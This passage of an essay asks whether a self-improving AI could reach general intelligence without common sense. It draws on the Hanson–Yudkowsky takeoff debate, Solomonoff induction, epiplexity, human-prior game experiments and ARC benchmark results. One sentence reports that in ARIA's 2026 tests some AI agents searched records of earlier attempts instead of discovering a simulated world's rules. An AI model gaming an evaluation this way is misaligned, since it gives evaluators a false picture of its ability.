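The equation assumes that each gain makes the next one easier in exact proportion. A more general version is $dy/dt = my^k$. If $k$ is above 1, ability becomes infinite in a finite time, which in practice means it grows until something else stops it. If $k$ is below 1, growth continues but its percentage rate keeps falling. Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI would probably "either flatline or blow up", because only a narrow range of values would produce progress that looked gradual to humans. Eurisko had flatlined, and a program that speeds up other programs also flatlines when someone runs it on its own code.

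Hanson objected that feedback of this kind is common in economics. A larger population includes more inventors, whose inventions can support a larger population, and cheaper transport makes larger markets possible. None of these loops has let one small group take over the world. Yudkowsky answered that all these loops depended on human brains, which nobody had ever redesigned.

Neither man had a measurement of $k$ for a mind, so we cannot use the mathematics to decide between them. It also treats ability as a single number and leaves out what the system has yet to learn about the world. If a system needs new observations for its next improvement, it can improve only as fast as the observations arrive.

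### Hall and the bootstrap fallacy

In 2007, a year before the debate began, J. Storrs Hall asked whether there is a level of learning ability above which a system can improve itself indefinitely. He called this "universality", by analogy with the universal computer, which can run any program. Sceptics who spoke of the bootstrap fallacy thought there was no such level.

Hall gave three arguments for their side. The first was that animals such as crows, dolphins and chimpanzees all learn, but each species has a ceiling, and no chimpanzee will ever build even a chimp-level AI. Humans also seem to learn in fixed phases and then settle down, so no known intelligence is clearly universal. The second was that AI researchers had tried for half a century to build open-ended learners, and every one had stalled. The third was that inductive bias forces a trade-off between a learner's speed and the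 range of things it can learn.

A footnote to the second argument is especially relevant to common sense. The obvious way for a program to extend itself is to write more code, but research on automatic programming had almost died out by the time Hall wrote. Lou Steinberg suggested to him that understanding a specification much simpler than the program it describes requires arbitrary real-world knowledge. For example, a programmer asked for a program to book meeting rooms has to know, without being told, that two groups can't use one room at once and that few people want a meeting at 3 a.m. If Steinberg was right, a system without common sense could still speed up its own code, because that goal is easy to state exactly, but it would struggle to write most of the programs people want.

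On the other side, Hall argued that past failures prove little. No factory had ever copied itself, but living cells do. Evolution is a search process, as AM was, and by the same reasoning it should have stalled at single-celled life. It didn't, so there must be some way to keep a search productive as its results become more complex. In theory, there is also a method of prediction that can find any regularity in a series of symbols. No computer can carry it out exactly, but Hall saw no barrier to ever better approximations. He also thought humans had achieved so much more than Neanderthals and chimpanzees that only a general learning ability could explain the difference. This argument is close to Yudkowsky's and open to the same reply about culture.

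Hall found the example of science most persuasive. The scientific community keeps going even though each scientist forgets things, grows old and may cling to a wrong theory, because other people try other assumptions and somebody eventually finds a set that fits. Alfred Wegener, for example, defended continental drift against the accepted view in his field. Hall saw no upper limit on what such a community could learn. Anyone who could build a machine with human-level intelligence could also build a community of such machines, so he concluded that universality was possible.

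He guessed that the average person falls just short of universality, while a research scientist with an IQ of about 140 reaches it. This guess is weakly supported, since science may owe its range more to writing and the division of labour than to any one scientist's IQ. But it led him to predict that unlimited self-improvement would need a whole community of machines at the level of research scientists, so any takeoff would be slower than many people imagined. He also thought the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, but language models have become much better at programming than he expected.

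Science, Hall's best example of an unlimited learner, shows that a system can go far beyond common sense and even overturn parts of it. For example, people had to give up the idea that "down" is the same direction everywhere before they could understand planets. But every scientist had common sense before starting to do science, and science itself accumulated its knowledge over centuries, so the example doesn't support the idea that a system could do this without having had common sense first.

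### AlphaGo Zero as evidence

In October 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. MIRI (2017) reported that it reached superhuman strength within three days without learning from human games. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted it as evidence for his side of the debate. Players had built up opening patterns and tactics over centuries, and experts taught them to children from an early age. AlphaGo Zero used none of this and played better than the earlier versions that had learned from it. It also had a simpler design, using one neural network where earlier versions had used two.

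Yudkowsky anticipated an objection from Hanson's side. Go is a closed system, so a program can produce all the experience it needs by playing itself, but the real world is full of facts that a learner has to observe, and humans needed centuries to collect them. Yudkowsky doubted that this would hold back a machine for long. People learn such facts from each other, so a machine with a suitable architecture should be able to learn them from people too, and much faster.

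Hanson replied that his view had always allowed narrow tools to make quick progress without much content. He thought one capable system that relies on one simple tool gives little evidence of how complex a broadly capable system must be. The best evidence would come from broad systems themselves, and the human brain was the main example.

AlphaGo Zero showed that expertise people have built up over centuries can fall far short of what is possible, which is a problem for the view that human knowledge is a high barrier. But everything about good play in Go follows from the rules, so enough computation can replace any amount of human experience. Much of common sense consists of facts that could have been otherwise, so a learner must observe them or be told them. No amount of self-play would teach it that glass is brittle, or that people forgive behavior in a cat that they would resent in a guest.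 The program's success is strong evidence that a learner can skip human knowledge it could derive for itself, but very weak evidence that it can skip the rest.

### Chollet's objection and the reply

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued against the idea of an intelligence explosion later the same year. He held that most human ability lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. He wrote that a clever person raised in the jungle "is but a hairless ape", and he expected a superhuman brain in a human body to achieve about as much as a clever person does today. He thought civilisation as a whole had long been improving itself, and that a better brain would be one more part of that process. Yudkowsky answered his essay almost paragraph by paragraph in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

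One of his examples was children who grow up without human company and, he said, never fully acquire language or human behaviour. Yudkowsky compared this to the visual cortex, the part of the brain that handles sight, which doesn't develop well without visual input. Light was always present as the visual system evolved, so there was no selection for one that could develop without it. Human children have also always had other people around them. Their dependence on culture shows how human brains happen to develop, and another kind of learner might depend on it much less.

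Chollet also pointed out that people with exceptionally high IQs do not gain exceptional power over the world. Yudkowsky replied that even Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster. He argued that it also could not have contained much new machinery. If an ability needs ten genes and half the population carries each one, only about one person in a thousand will have all ten, too few for evolution to favour the combination. All humans therefore have nearly the same design, so comparisons between them are weak evidence of what a different design could do.

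Another of Yudkowsky's examples was a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, and thousands of people who coordinated their moves online. Kasparov won, which suggests that combining many brains is not very efficient. But he had learned from the same tradition of books, games and teachers as his opponents, so the game has little bearing on how well he would have played without that tradition.

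Yudkowsky's best reply to Chollet was that civilisation is itself a self-taught system. Humans "didn't learn from aliens", he wrote, and all the knowledge now in books came at some point from people who did not have it. This is hard to deny, and it shows that learners can produce a civilisation's worth of knowledge without inheriting it. But doing so took many thousands of years, billions of people and constant contact with the physical world. Yudkowsky also wrote that proving *some* experience is necessary does not prove that a large amount is. That is true, but it provides no estimate of how small the amount could be.

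The two also disagreed about whether scientific progress speeds up further progress. Chollet thought that science advances at a roughly constant pace despite its growing resources, because something always becomes a bottleneck. Yudkowsky agreed that recent science had not sped up much, but he blamed human institutions and noted that the world economy has grown exponentially. He imagined researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster, and suggested that AI research might then move only fifty times faster because experiments would still take time and computing power. He therefore accepted that bottlenecks matter, though a fiftyfold gain would still be enormous.

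### How the dispute has aged

Some of the disagreements between Hanson and Yudkowsky now have fairly clear answers. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc was a dead end, but Hanson better predicted how AI research would develop. Most leading systems now use versions of one design, the transformer, and developers routinely adapt networks that others have trained. Yudkowsky had expected AI projects to share little of what they learned, like separate species that do not exchange genes. Hanson also said in 2011 that most successes in AI come when cheaper hardware lets people apply old methods on a larger scale, which describes much of the history of deep learning since then. Yudkowsky had thought that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, might be able to run a mind about as capable as a human one.

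The dispute over content is much harder to settle, because neither man made a prediction precise enough for the evidence from language models to prove him wrong. These models get most of their broad knowledge from an enormous amount of human writing, as Hanson's view would suggest. But nobody had to enter that knowledge fact by fact, because a fairly simple, general learning method extracted it from text, much as Yudkowsky's imagined AI would take what it needed from the Internet. Still, the method is not the efficient learner he had in mind, since it needs far more text than any person could read.

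A system that reached the same breadth with very little human data would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky's view. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview about the risks of AI, Hanson says his view could also shift with evidence of single innovations that greatly improve a system's performance, or of important differences in architecture between human and other primate brains. The transformer is plausibly such an innovation, although developers needed huge amounts of hardware and human text to get its full benefit.

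## What a learner must be given and what it must find out

Hanson and Yudkowsky had no way to measure how much a learner needs to be told. Learning theory offers some measures, at least for idealised learners. These measures start from a proof that a learner with no assumptions cannot learn anything.

### No free lunch

In the essay that Yudkowsky answered in 2017, Chollet argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems.

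A small example shows why. Suppose an object made of glass or plastic falls from a table or a high shelf onto tile or carpet. There are eight possible falls, and in each one the object either breaks or survives. A learner has seen five of them. The glass broke when it fell from the table onto tile, but survived when it fell from the table onto carpet. The plastic survived falls onto tile from both heights, and onto carpet from the table. The learner has not seen glass fall from the shelf onto either surface, or plastic fall from the shelf onto carpet.

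There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign an outcome to all eight falls, and 2³ = 8 of them fit the five observations. A sensible learner might predict that the glass will break on the tile and the other two objects will survive, while a perverse learner predicts the opposite in all three cases.

| Glass, shelf, tile | Glass, shelf, carpet | Plastic, shelf, carpet | Sensible learner's errors | Perverse learner's errors |
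|---|---|---|---|---|
| breaks | breaks | breaks | 2 | 1 |
| breaks | breaks | survives | 1 | 2 |
| breaks | survives | breaks | 1 | 2 |
| breaks | survives | survives | 0 | 3 |
| survives | breaks | breaks | 3 | 0 |
| survives | breaks | survives | 2 | 1 |
| survives | survives | breaks | 2 | 1 |
| survives | survives | survives | 1 | 2 |

Each learner makes 12 errors over the eight cases, an average of 1.5. Any other set of predictions has the same average, because one of the eight functions always agrees with it completely, three disagree once, three disagree twice and one disagrees every time:

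$$\frac{1\cdot 0+3\cdot 1+3\cdot 2+1\cdot 3}{8}=1.5$$

Tossing a coin would do equally well. The five observations don't help here because the average weights every function equally, including those in which a glass that breaks when it falls off a table survives a fall from higher up. The theorem describes a world unlike ours, where the past has no bearing on the future.

In the reply that MIRI published, Yudkowsky made this point with coins. Someone who thinks every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely will still expect tails half the time after a thousand heads in a row. Laplace's rule of succession assumes only that the coin has some fixed chance of landing heads, which could be anything from 0 to 1. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, it puts the chance of heads on the next flip at

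$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

so four heads and no tails give 5/6. Nobody has to tell the rule which way the coin leans. If the coin is fair, the rule does slightly worse than a fixed guess of 50%, but the loss is small. It also misses patterns such as one head followed by two tails, over and over, which a person soon spots. In a world with regularities, then, some learners are more general than others, even though none is best in every world one could describe.

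Laplace's rule relies on a prior, an inductive bias written as the probabilities a learner holds before it sees any data. A prior can work like imaginary experience. Yudkowsky describes a learner that starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails, so it first estimates the chance of heads at 73%. If the coin really lands heads 7% of the time, a thousand flips will bring the estimate down to about 13%, while Laplace's rule would give about 7%. A learner with a wrong prior of this kind needs more data but can still learn. Yudkowsky offered this as one possible answer to Chollet, who doubted that a newborn human brain could control an octopus's body, because the brain has built-in expectations of hands and a mouth.

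The assumptions a learner needs can therefore be quite weak, and none of them has to be about glass.

### Solomonoff induction

In arguing for general learners, Hall mentioned a method of prediction that can find any regularity in a series of symbols. This is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It assumes only that some computer program generates the data and that shorter programs are more likely.

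The learner receives a string of bits one at a time and has to predict the next bit. It considers every program that could have printed the string so far, and gives a program of length $|p|$ bits the weight $2^{-|p|}$. Every extra bit halves the weight, so a 110-bit program has 1/1,024 of the weight of a 100-bit one. When a new bit arrives, the learner discards every program that would have printed something else. The weight behind a string $x$ is therefore

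$$M(x)=\sum_{p\ \text{prints}\ x\ldots}2^{-|p|}$$

and the learner predicts the next bit by comparing the weight of the surviving programs that print 1 with the weight of those that print 0. The coding forbids any program that begins with another complete program, which keeps the total weight at or below 1.

The case where the data contain no randomness shows why this works. Suppose the learner always predicts whichever of the two outcomes has more weight. Each time it is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight was on the wrong outcome, and the learner discards that weight. After $m$ mistakes, at most $2^{-m}$ of the weight is left. The true program is never discarded, and if it is $K$ bits long, its weight is $2^{-K}$, so the learner can make at most $K$ mistakes, however long the sequence is.

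Most real processes are partly random, so Solomonoff later proved a more general result. Let $K$ be the length in bits of the shortest description of the true process, $p_t$ the true probability that the next bit is 1, and $q_t$ the learner's estimate. Then the total expected squared error, added up over all time, satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(q_t-p_t)^2\ \le\ \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K$$

For a process with $K$ = 1,000 bits, the limit is about 347. An estimate off by 0.5 adds 0.25 to the total, so the learner can expect at most about 1,386 estimates that bad, even if it runs forever. Over a million predictions, the average squared error is at most 0.000347, or a typical error of about two percentage points.

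This is a remarkable result for a learner that starts with no facts. A simple law adds little to $K$ and takes little data to learn, but arbitrary facts that can't be compressed add their full length. Suppose a town has a thousand households, and each is as likely as not to keep a cat, regardless of its neighbours. A list of the cat owners takes about 1,000 bits, and even an ideal learner will guess wrong for about 500 households.

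The length of a program also depends on its language. Adding an interpreter lets a program written in one language run in another, so $K$ can change by no more than the interpreter's length. If the interpreter is 10,000 bits long, the limit in the example rises from 347 to about 3,812. The increase makes no difference in the long run, but it can matter a great deal to a learner with little data. A language with a single short command for "falls and breaks" would allow short descriptions of everyday accidents. Common sense can enter through the choice of language, much as some of AM's mathematics came from Lisp.

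### Bad priors and impossible computations

Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice matters much more for a learner that acts. They studied AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter had proposed. It uses Solomonoff's method to weigh possible environments and takes the actions with the highest expected reward.

One example is the "dogmatic prior", which gives a high weight to the hypothesis that the world behaves normally while the agent follows a certain routine, but never rewards the agent again once it departs from that routine. While the agent follows the routine, this hypothesis and the normal one predict exactly the same observations, so nothing the agent sees can count against it. The designer can set the weight high enough to keep the agent on the routine whenever it expects more than some chosen amount of reward from doing so,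 however small. If rewards run from 0 to 1, for instance, that amount could be 0.01.

Another of their priors makes every action look equally good to an agent with a finite lifetime. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior", which stops a version of AIXI with limited computing power from taking any action.

These priors are contrived. Leike and Hutter call the machine behind the second one unnatural, because even its shortest program is longer than the agent's life. But each prior still gives some weight to every computable environment, so having a broad prior is not enough to protect an agent. Events will eventually correct a passive predictor, but an agent whose prior makes it avoid dropping a glass may never find out what would happen if it did. The usual remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions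 Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. A learner that acts therefore needs a tendency to try things as well as a prior.

Solomonoff induction is also impossible to compute exactly, because some programs run forever without printing their next bit, and no general procedure can identify all of them. Even a learner that considered only programs of up to 1,000 bits would have about 2 × 10³⁰¹ to try. Any practical learner must ignore nearly all of these, and whatever determines which ones it ignores is a further inductive bias. The theory therefore shows that a general learner could start without common sense, but not how to build one that finishes in a practical amount of time.

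### What computation cannot supply

The list of cat owners is contingent information, meaning facts that could have been otherwise. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) use the same term in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* to distinguish such facts from general patterns that a model might learn without natural data.

A theorem called the data-processing inequality limits what a closed system can do about contingent information. Let $W$ be the state of the world, $X$ everything a system starts with, and $Y$ anything it computes from $X$ without further contact with the world. Then

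$$I(W;Y)\le I(W;X)$$

where $I$ is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose nothing in a program depends on whether people in a certain country drive on the left or the right. Then $I(W;X)=0$ for that question, and it will still be zero after a million years of self-improvement. The program might work out that drivers should all keep to the same side, because that follows from wanting to avoid collisions. It might even become so good at learning that one glimpse of a street would settle the matter. But it needs the glimpse.

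Real programs are not quite so isolated, because their code and hardware carry traces of the people who made them. A clever system could infer a lot from those traces. The inequality only prevents it from ending up with more information about the world than the traces contained.

The same reasoning seems to imply that AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned almost nothing. The rules of chess and the training program are both short, and by the standard measures, running a short program adds hardly any information. But the trained network takes up megabytes and plays better than any human. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trace the puzzle to the assumption that observers have unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out every consequence of the rules at once and would gain nothing from the trained network, but a learner with limited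 computing power would gain a lot from it.

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that takes this limit into account. Among all programs that run within a time limit $T$, take the program $P$ that gives the shortest total description of some data $X$, which means the one that minimises

$$|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

The length of this program, $|P|$, is the "epiplexity" of the data, or the amount of structure a learner with that time limit can extract. The second term measures what still looks random to the learner.

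They tested the idea on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on or off at each step by a fixed rule based on each cell and its two neighbours. They trained language models to take a random row of 64 cells and predict its state 48 steps later. With rule 15, the models soon predicted perfectly, and there was little to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress at all. With rule 54, they kept improving with more computing power, and the measured epiplexity was high. The three rules are about equally short and take the same work to run, but only rule 54 produced a lot of structure that a limited learner could use.

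A learner can even learn methods that the process that generated its data never used. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities, then showed the model the table with some entries missing. The program that generated the sequences read the full table. To predict well, the model had to estimate the missing entries from the sequence itself, and it learned to do so.

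Their discussion of the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid, is even closer to common sense. Some patterns of cells hold together, travel and collide. An observer who lacks the computing power to simulate every cell can still predict a lot by learning what kinds of pattern there are and how they move, even though the rules contain nothing about such objects. Everyday knowledge of glasses and tables is plausibly a set of similar shortcuts, which people need because they cannot calculate what every atom will do. If so, a system that already knew the laws of physics could discover some of this knowledge by simulation.

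The data-processing inequality still holds under this reply. A system can learn a great deal about rule 54 by simulating it, but nothing about whether the world outside follows it. Finzi and colleagues also warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure will help with any particular task.

### That Alien Message

But a system may need only a few observations. Yudkowsky argued in his 2008 story *That Alien Message* that people greatly underestimate how much a sufficiently intelligent observer could infer from very little data.

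In the story, the average person has an IQ of 140, and stars begin to change brightness at a rate of one per second, each change giving one bit. The flickering stops after about a month and a half and 4,194,304 bits. Scientists find that the bits form a grid. After years of work, their two main theories are that the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space and that it encodes a cellular automaton. Ten years later a second grid begins to arrive, and its first 128 bits rule out the automaton. The third grid requires a major change to the equations of motion, the fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as the scientists expected.

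In Yudkowsky's parable, the humans stand in for a fast AI, and the slow, rather stupid aliens who send the message stand in for its makers. He concludes that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would have general relativity as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. He accepts that there is a limit, because one new bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, but he thinks that limit is far above anything humans have achieved.

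In a 2023 reply, a computational physicist who writes as titotal agreed that the first few frames would be very informative. From two pictures of an apple that has turned slightly, a system could guess that the red patch is a solid three-dimensional object, since points near its centre shift more than those near its edge. Three frames would reveal acceleration. After that, each new frame of the same scene adds less, and the two-thousandth adds practically nothing.

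The frames also fit too many theories. Objects might fall because the ground pulls on everything equally, or because the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. The attraction between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is under three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on each of them billions of times harder. Two apples falling side by side therefore do not visibly move towards each other, which could look like evidence against Newton's claim that all masses attract. To measure such a force, Henry Cavendish needed a heavy ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out the wind. Thinking about ordinary video cannot replace an experiment like that. At the end of his essay, titotal reveals that the apple and grass pictures he had asked readers to study were computer graphics, made with software that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

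The two writers are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky wrote that the machine would *think of* general relativity, which is believable. Einstein started from the likeness between gravity and an accelerating cabin, and such a cabin is one of titotal's rival explanations. But titotal is right that thinking of a theory is much easier than finding out whether it is true. The equations of general relativity may be short, but a program that reproduces the video must also describe the apple, the camera and the light. A crude rule for falling would fit the frames just as well.

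The story is also weaker evidence about common sense than about physics. Its human scientists have grown up in a rich world, and they already have geometry, statistics and the idea of a picture. One early reader objected that they could analyse the signals only because of this experience. Before they outwit the aliens, they also get access to the aliens' internet and read their physics papers, so they inherit the results of the aliens' experiments. Superhuman inference might enormously reduce the number of observations a system needs, but somebody still has to make the right ones.

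In 2026 the British research agency ARIA described tests in which AI agents have to discover the hidden rules of a simulated world. In early runs, instead of working out the rules themselves, some agents tried to look through the records of previous attempts, which usually takes less work than repeating the experiments.

### What familiar cues are worth in a video game

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much time prior knowledge saves people. They built a game in which a figure must climb ladders, avoid spikes and a monster, pick up a key and reach a door. They told players only to use the arrow keys and finish quickly. They then redrew the game to hide one kind of cue at a time, without changing the layout, the goal or the shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version.

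| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain coloured blocks replace the objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background texture disguises ladders and platforms | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for the monster | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with the disguised ladders, but no two look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
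| Decoy blocks hide which blocks are objects | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues hidden | 20 | 40 |

People took about 2.4 times as long when they lost specific knowledge, such as what a key is for, and more than four times as long when they lost the more general expectation that distinct objects are worth investigating. With every visual cue hidden, they took 11 times as long and moved around almost at random. The true figure may be higher, because many players quit that version before finishing. So many quit that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25 to encourage people to stay. In every version, players still knew that things fall, which way each arrow key should move the figure, and that games have goals.

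To check whether the redrawn screens were just harder to look at, the researchers trained a learning program on a simpler game with the same kinds of change. Hiding the meanings, the objects or the ladders made no significant difference to the program, so the pictures themselves had not become harder to process. But the program needed nearly twice as many moves when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers attributed this to its type of neural network, whose design includes an assumption about visual similarity.

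People who played this simpler game needed about 3,000 key presses with normal pictures and 6,500 with meaningless ones, while the program needed about 4 million with either. Hiding what the objects were roughly doubled the number of presses people needed, but they still learned about 600 times faster than the program. Part of that gap must come from knowledge the meaningless pictures didn't hide, and part may come from a better way of learning, but the experiment cannot separate the two.

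Prior knowledge can also hurt. In a game with a robot, a princess and some hidden rewards, 30 people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. Eurisko's odd fleets had a similar advantage over players who had preconceptions about what a navy should look like.

People finished the game even with nearly all its cues hidden, so in this setting common sense helped them finish faster but was not strictly necessary. They died 40 times before finishing, but each death only meant starting again. A robot that learned about stairs through repeated falls would be expensive to repair.

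### Which parts of common sense a learner could derive

A learner could work out some common sense by reasoning alone. For example, if the water is in the glass and the glass is in the kitchen, then the water is in the kitchen. The same is true of counting, the order of events and the consequences of any rules the learner already has. A self-improving system with enough computing power would not need anyone to supply these.

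Other parts of common-sense knowledge require observation, but almost any observation will do. These include knowing that the world has three dimensions, that it contains separate objects which hold together as they move, and that things which look alike tend to behave alike. A good learner could plausibly get this knowledge from a modest amount of video. Dubey and colleagues' results suggest that it is among the most useful parts of common sense, and babies start to show some of it within their first few months.

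The brittleness of glass is a harder case. A system that knew the laws of physics and what glass is made of could, in principle, calculate that a dropped glass is likely to break. It could not do so without that knowledge, and even with it, watching a few glasses fall would be a better way to find out.

A learner could not work out from general laws that people drink from glasses, that a doorknob turns, or which sound means "lemon", because these facts depend on history and custom. It might predict some of human psychology from general principles. For example, any creatures that cooperate have a reason to resent broken promises. But it must learn from humans, or from what they have written, that people forgive a cat more readily than a guest, because that depends on how humans happen to have evolved and live.

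Nobody knows how many bits this last kind of knowledge takes up, but it may not be many by modern standards. If each of Cyc's 30 million assertions took 100 bits, which is a guess, they would fill about 375 megabytes, less than many films. The difficulty for a learner is recognising which bits matter, since few of the bits in a film are about doorknobs or promises. A learner with a better prior needs fewer examples to do this, and it can improve its prior using the tasks it has already learned.

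## Learning to learn

People who think a machine could reach general intelligence without a stock of common-sense knowledge usually argue that the ability to learn can take its place. Any stock of knowledge is finite, they argue, so a system will keep meeting situations its knowledge doesn't cover, where it must either acquire a new skill or fail. A good learner can also rebuild knowledge it lacks, which a store of facts can't do by itself. On this view, the ability to acquire skills is central to general intelligence, and any particular body of knowledge is secondary.

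Someone who last saw a kitchen in 1950 might put a metal dish in a microwave oven, but would learn not to after a single warning or a shower of sparks. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) propose measuring intelligence by how fast a system learns new tasks. They argue that the possible skills are effectively unlimited, so nobody could test them one by one. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of learning from rewards, and his former student Khurram Javed have a related "big world hypothesis", summarised on Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. They hold that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, so an agent must keep revising what it has learned. Both have a stake in this view because they founded a company to build such agents.

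The argument shows that a generally intelligent system must be able to learn, but not that it could learn without already knowing a lot. Lenat and Feigenbaum also started from the fact that the world is full of surprises, and they concluded that a system needs broad knowledge to fall back on. The visitor from 1950 can learn from one warning because they already know about ovens, sparks and fire. Whether a self-improving AI could reach general intelligence without common-sense knowledge therefore depends largely on how much of the ability to learn is itself knowledge.

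### Intelligence as efficient learning

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives the best-known definition that puts learning first. It defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it had. A person who plays chess well must be good at learning, because nobody is born knowing the game, but a chess program's skill may only show that its programmers were good at learning. Builders can raise a program's skill as much as they like by adding knowledge or training data.

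In outline, each task contributes

$$\frac{\text{skill}\times\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}$$

to the system's score, weighted by how much we value the task. Generalisation difficulty is high when the situations in the test differ a lot from those in training. Priors are the share of the solution that the system starts with. Suppose the shortest program that does a task well is 1,000 bits long, and that only 400 more bits would be needed by someone who could draw on everything already in the system. The system's priors are then 0.6. Experience is the relevant information that the system receives and has not yet absorbed, measured on the same scale.

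A perfect learner would absorb the remaining 400 bits the first time, so its experience would be 0.4. A slower learner might need to see the same information three times, giving it an experience of 1.2. If both end up equally skilled and we set the numerator to 1, the perfect learner scores 1/(0.6 + 0.4) = 1 and the slower one scores 1/(0.6 + 1.2) ≈ 0.56. With the same numerator, a system that started with nothing and absorbed all 1,000 bits at once would also score 1, because the formula adds built-in knowledge and experience together in the denominator. Chollet also lowers the difficulty term for a system that can already do the task.

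Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. Chollet offered the definition as a useful guide, not the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one form of intelligence, but doubts that the whole concept reduces to it.

Although the formula gives no credit for knowledge as such, Chollet did not think a learner could start blank. He argued that people learn efficiently because of their innate assumptions, and he adopted a theory from developmental psychology that sorts these into four systems of "core knowledge":

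- Objects hold together, do not vanish or appear from nowhere, and affect each other only by contact.
- Some objects are agents with goals. If one thing keeps following another, it may be chasing it.
- Small numbers of things can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances, directions, insides and outsides.

Although he was one of the strongest advocates of learning over knowledge, he recommended that builders of general AI program these principles in, which would give machines a small part of common sense at the start. He also held that a fair test should exclude anything a person has to learn, such as what a cat is or what an arrow means.

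### What the ARC tests have shown

Chollet built his test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), on those four systems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

The first edition gave good evidence that more knowledge alone is not enough. The winner of a 2020 competition solved 20% of the hidden puzzles. Over the next few years, developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, but *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the best scores stayed around 34% until early 2024. The top score in the 2024 competition was 55.5%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, credits high scores to systems that search for programs and adapt themselves to each puzzle during the test.

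A learner can also solve some of these puzzles without any text. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde reports training a small neural network from scratch on only ARC puzzles, in an hour and a half on a single graphics card. His network solved 44% of the first edition's public test set and 7% of the second edition. But as he points out, every concept in that first test set also appears in the training puzzles, so people had chosen which concepts the network should learn.

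The third edition, ARC-AGI-3, replaced the grids with small turn-based games that have no instructions. The player must explore, work out the goal and reach it. The Decoder's *New ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows that humans still outperform LLMs* reports that the games rely on core knowledge and leave out language, trivia and cultural symbols. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that learns as efficiently as humans.

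When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best AI systems scored below 1%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both figures. Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to fit the model's context window.

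| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did much better in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The article also warns against the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the Standard harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that similar settings tripled Sol's score.

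Astra is not retrained during a game, so it can keep what it learns about that game only in its notes or its preserved reasoning. A harness that discards most of the reasoning also discards part of what the model has learned, which would explain the gap. Human players keep their memories between moves, which is a reason to think the Provider Adapter is fairer to the model. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it.

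In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The human figures came from about 500 members of the public. The result was a surprise because ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more exploration than people. It is strong evidence against the claim that AI systems cannot learn quickly in unfamiliar settings.

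Still, counting actions measures only the experience in Chollet's formula, not the priors, and Astra's priors include whatever it absorbed from an enormous amount of human writing. In 2019 Chollet advised against using this kind of test on systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes. By that standard, Astra shows how well a system can learn after inheriting human knowledge, but does not show how well it would learn without that knowledge.

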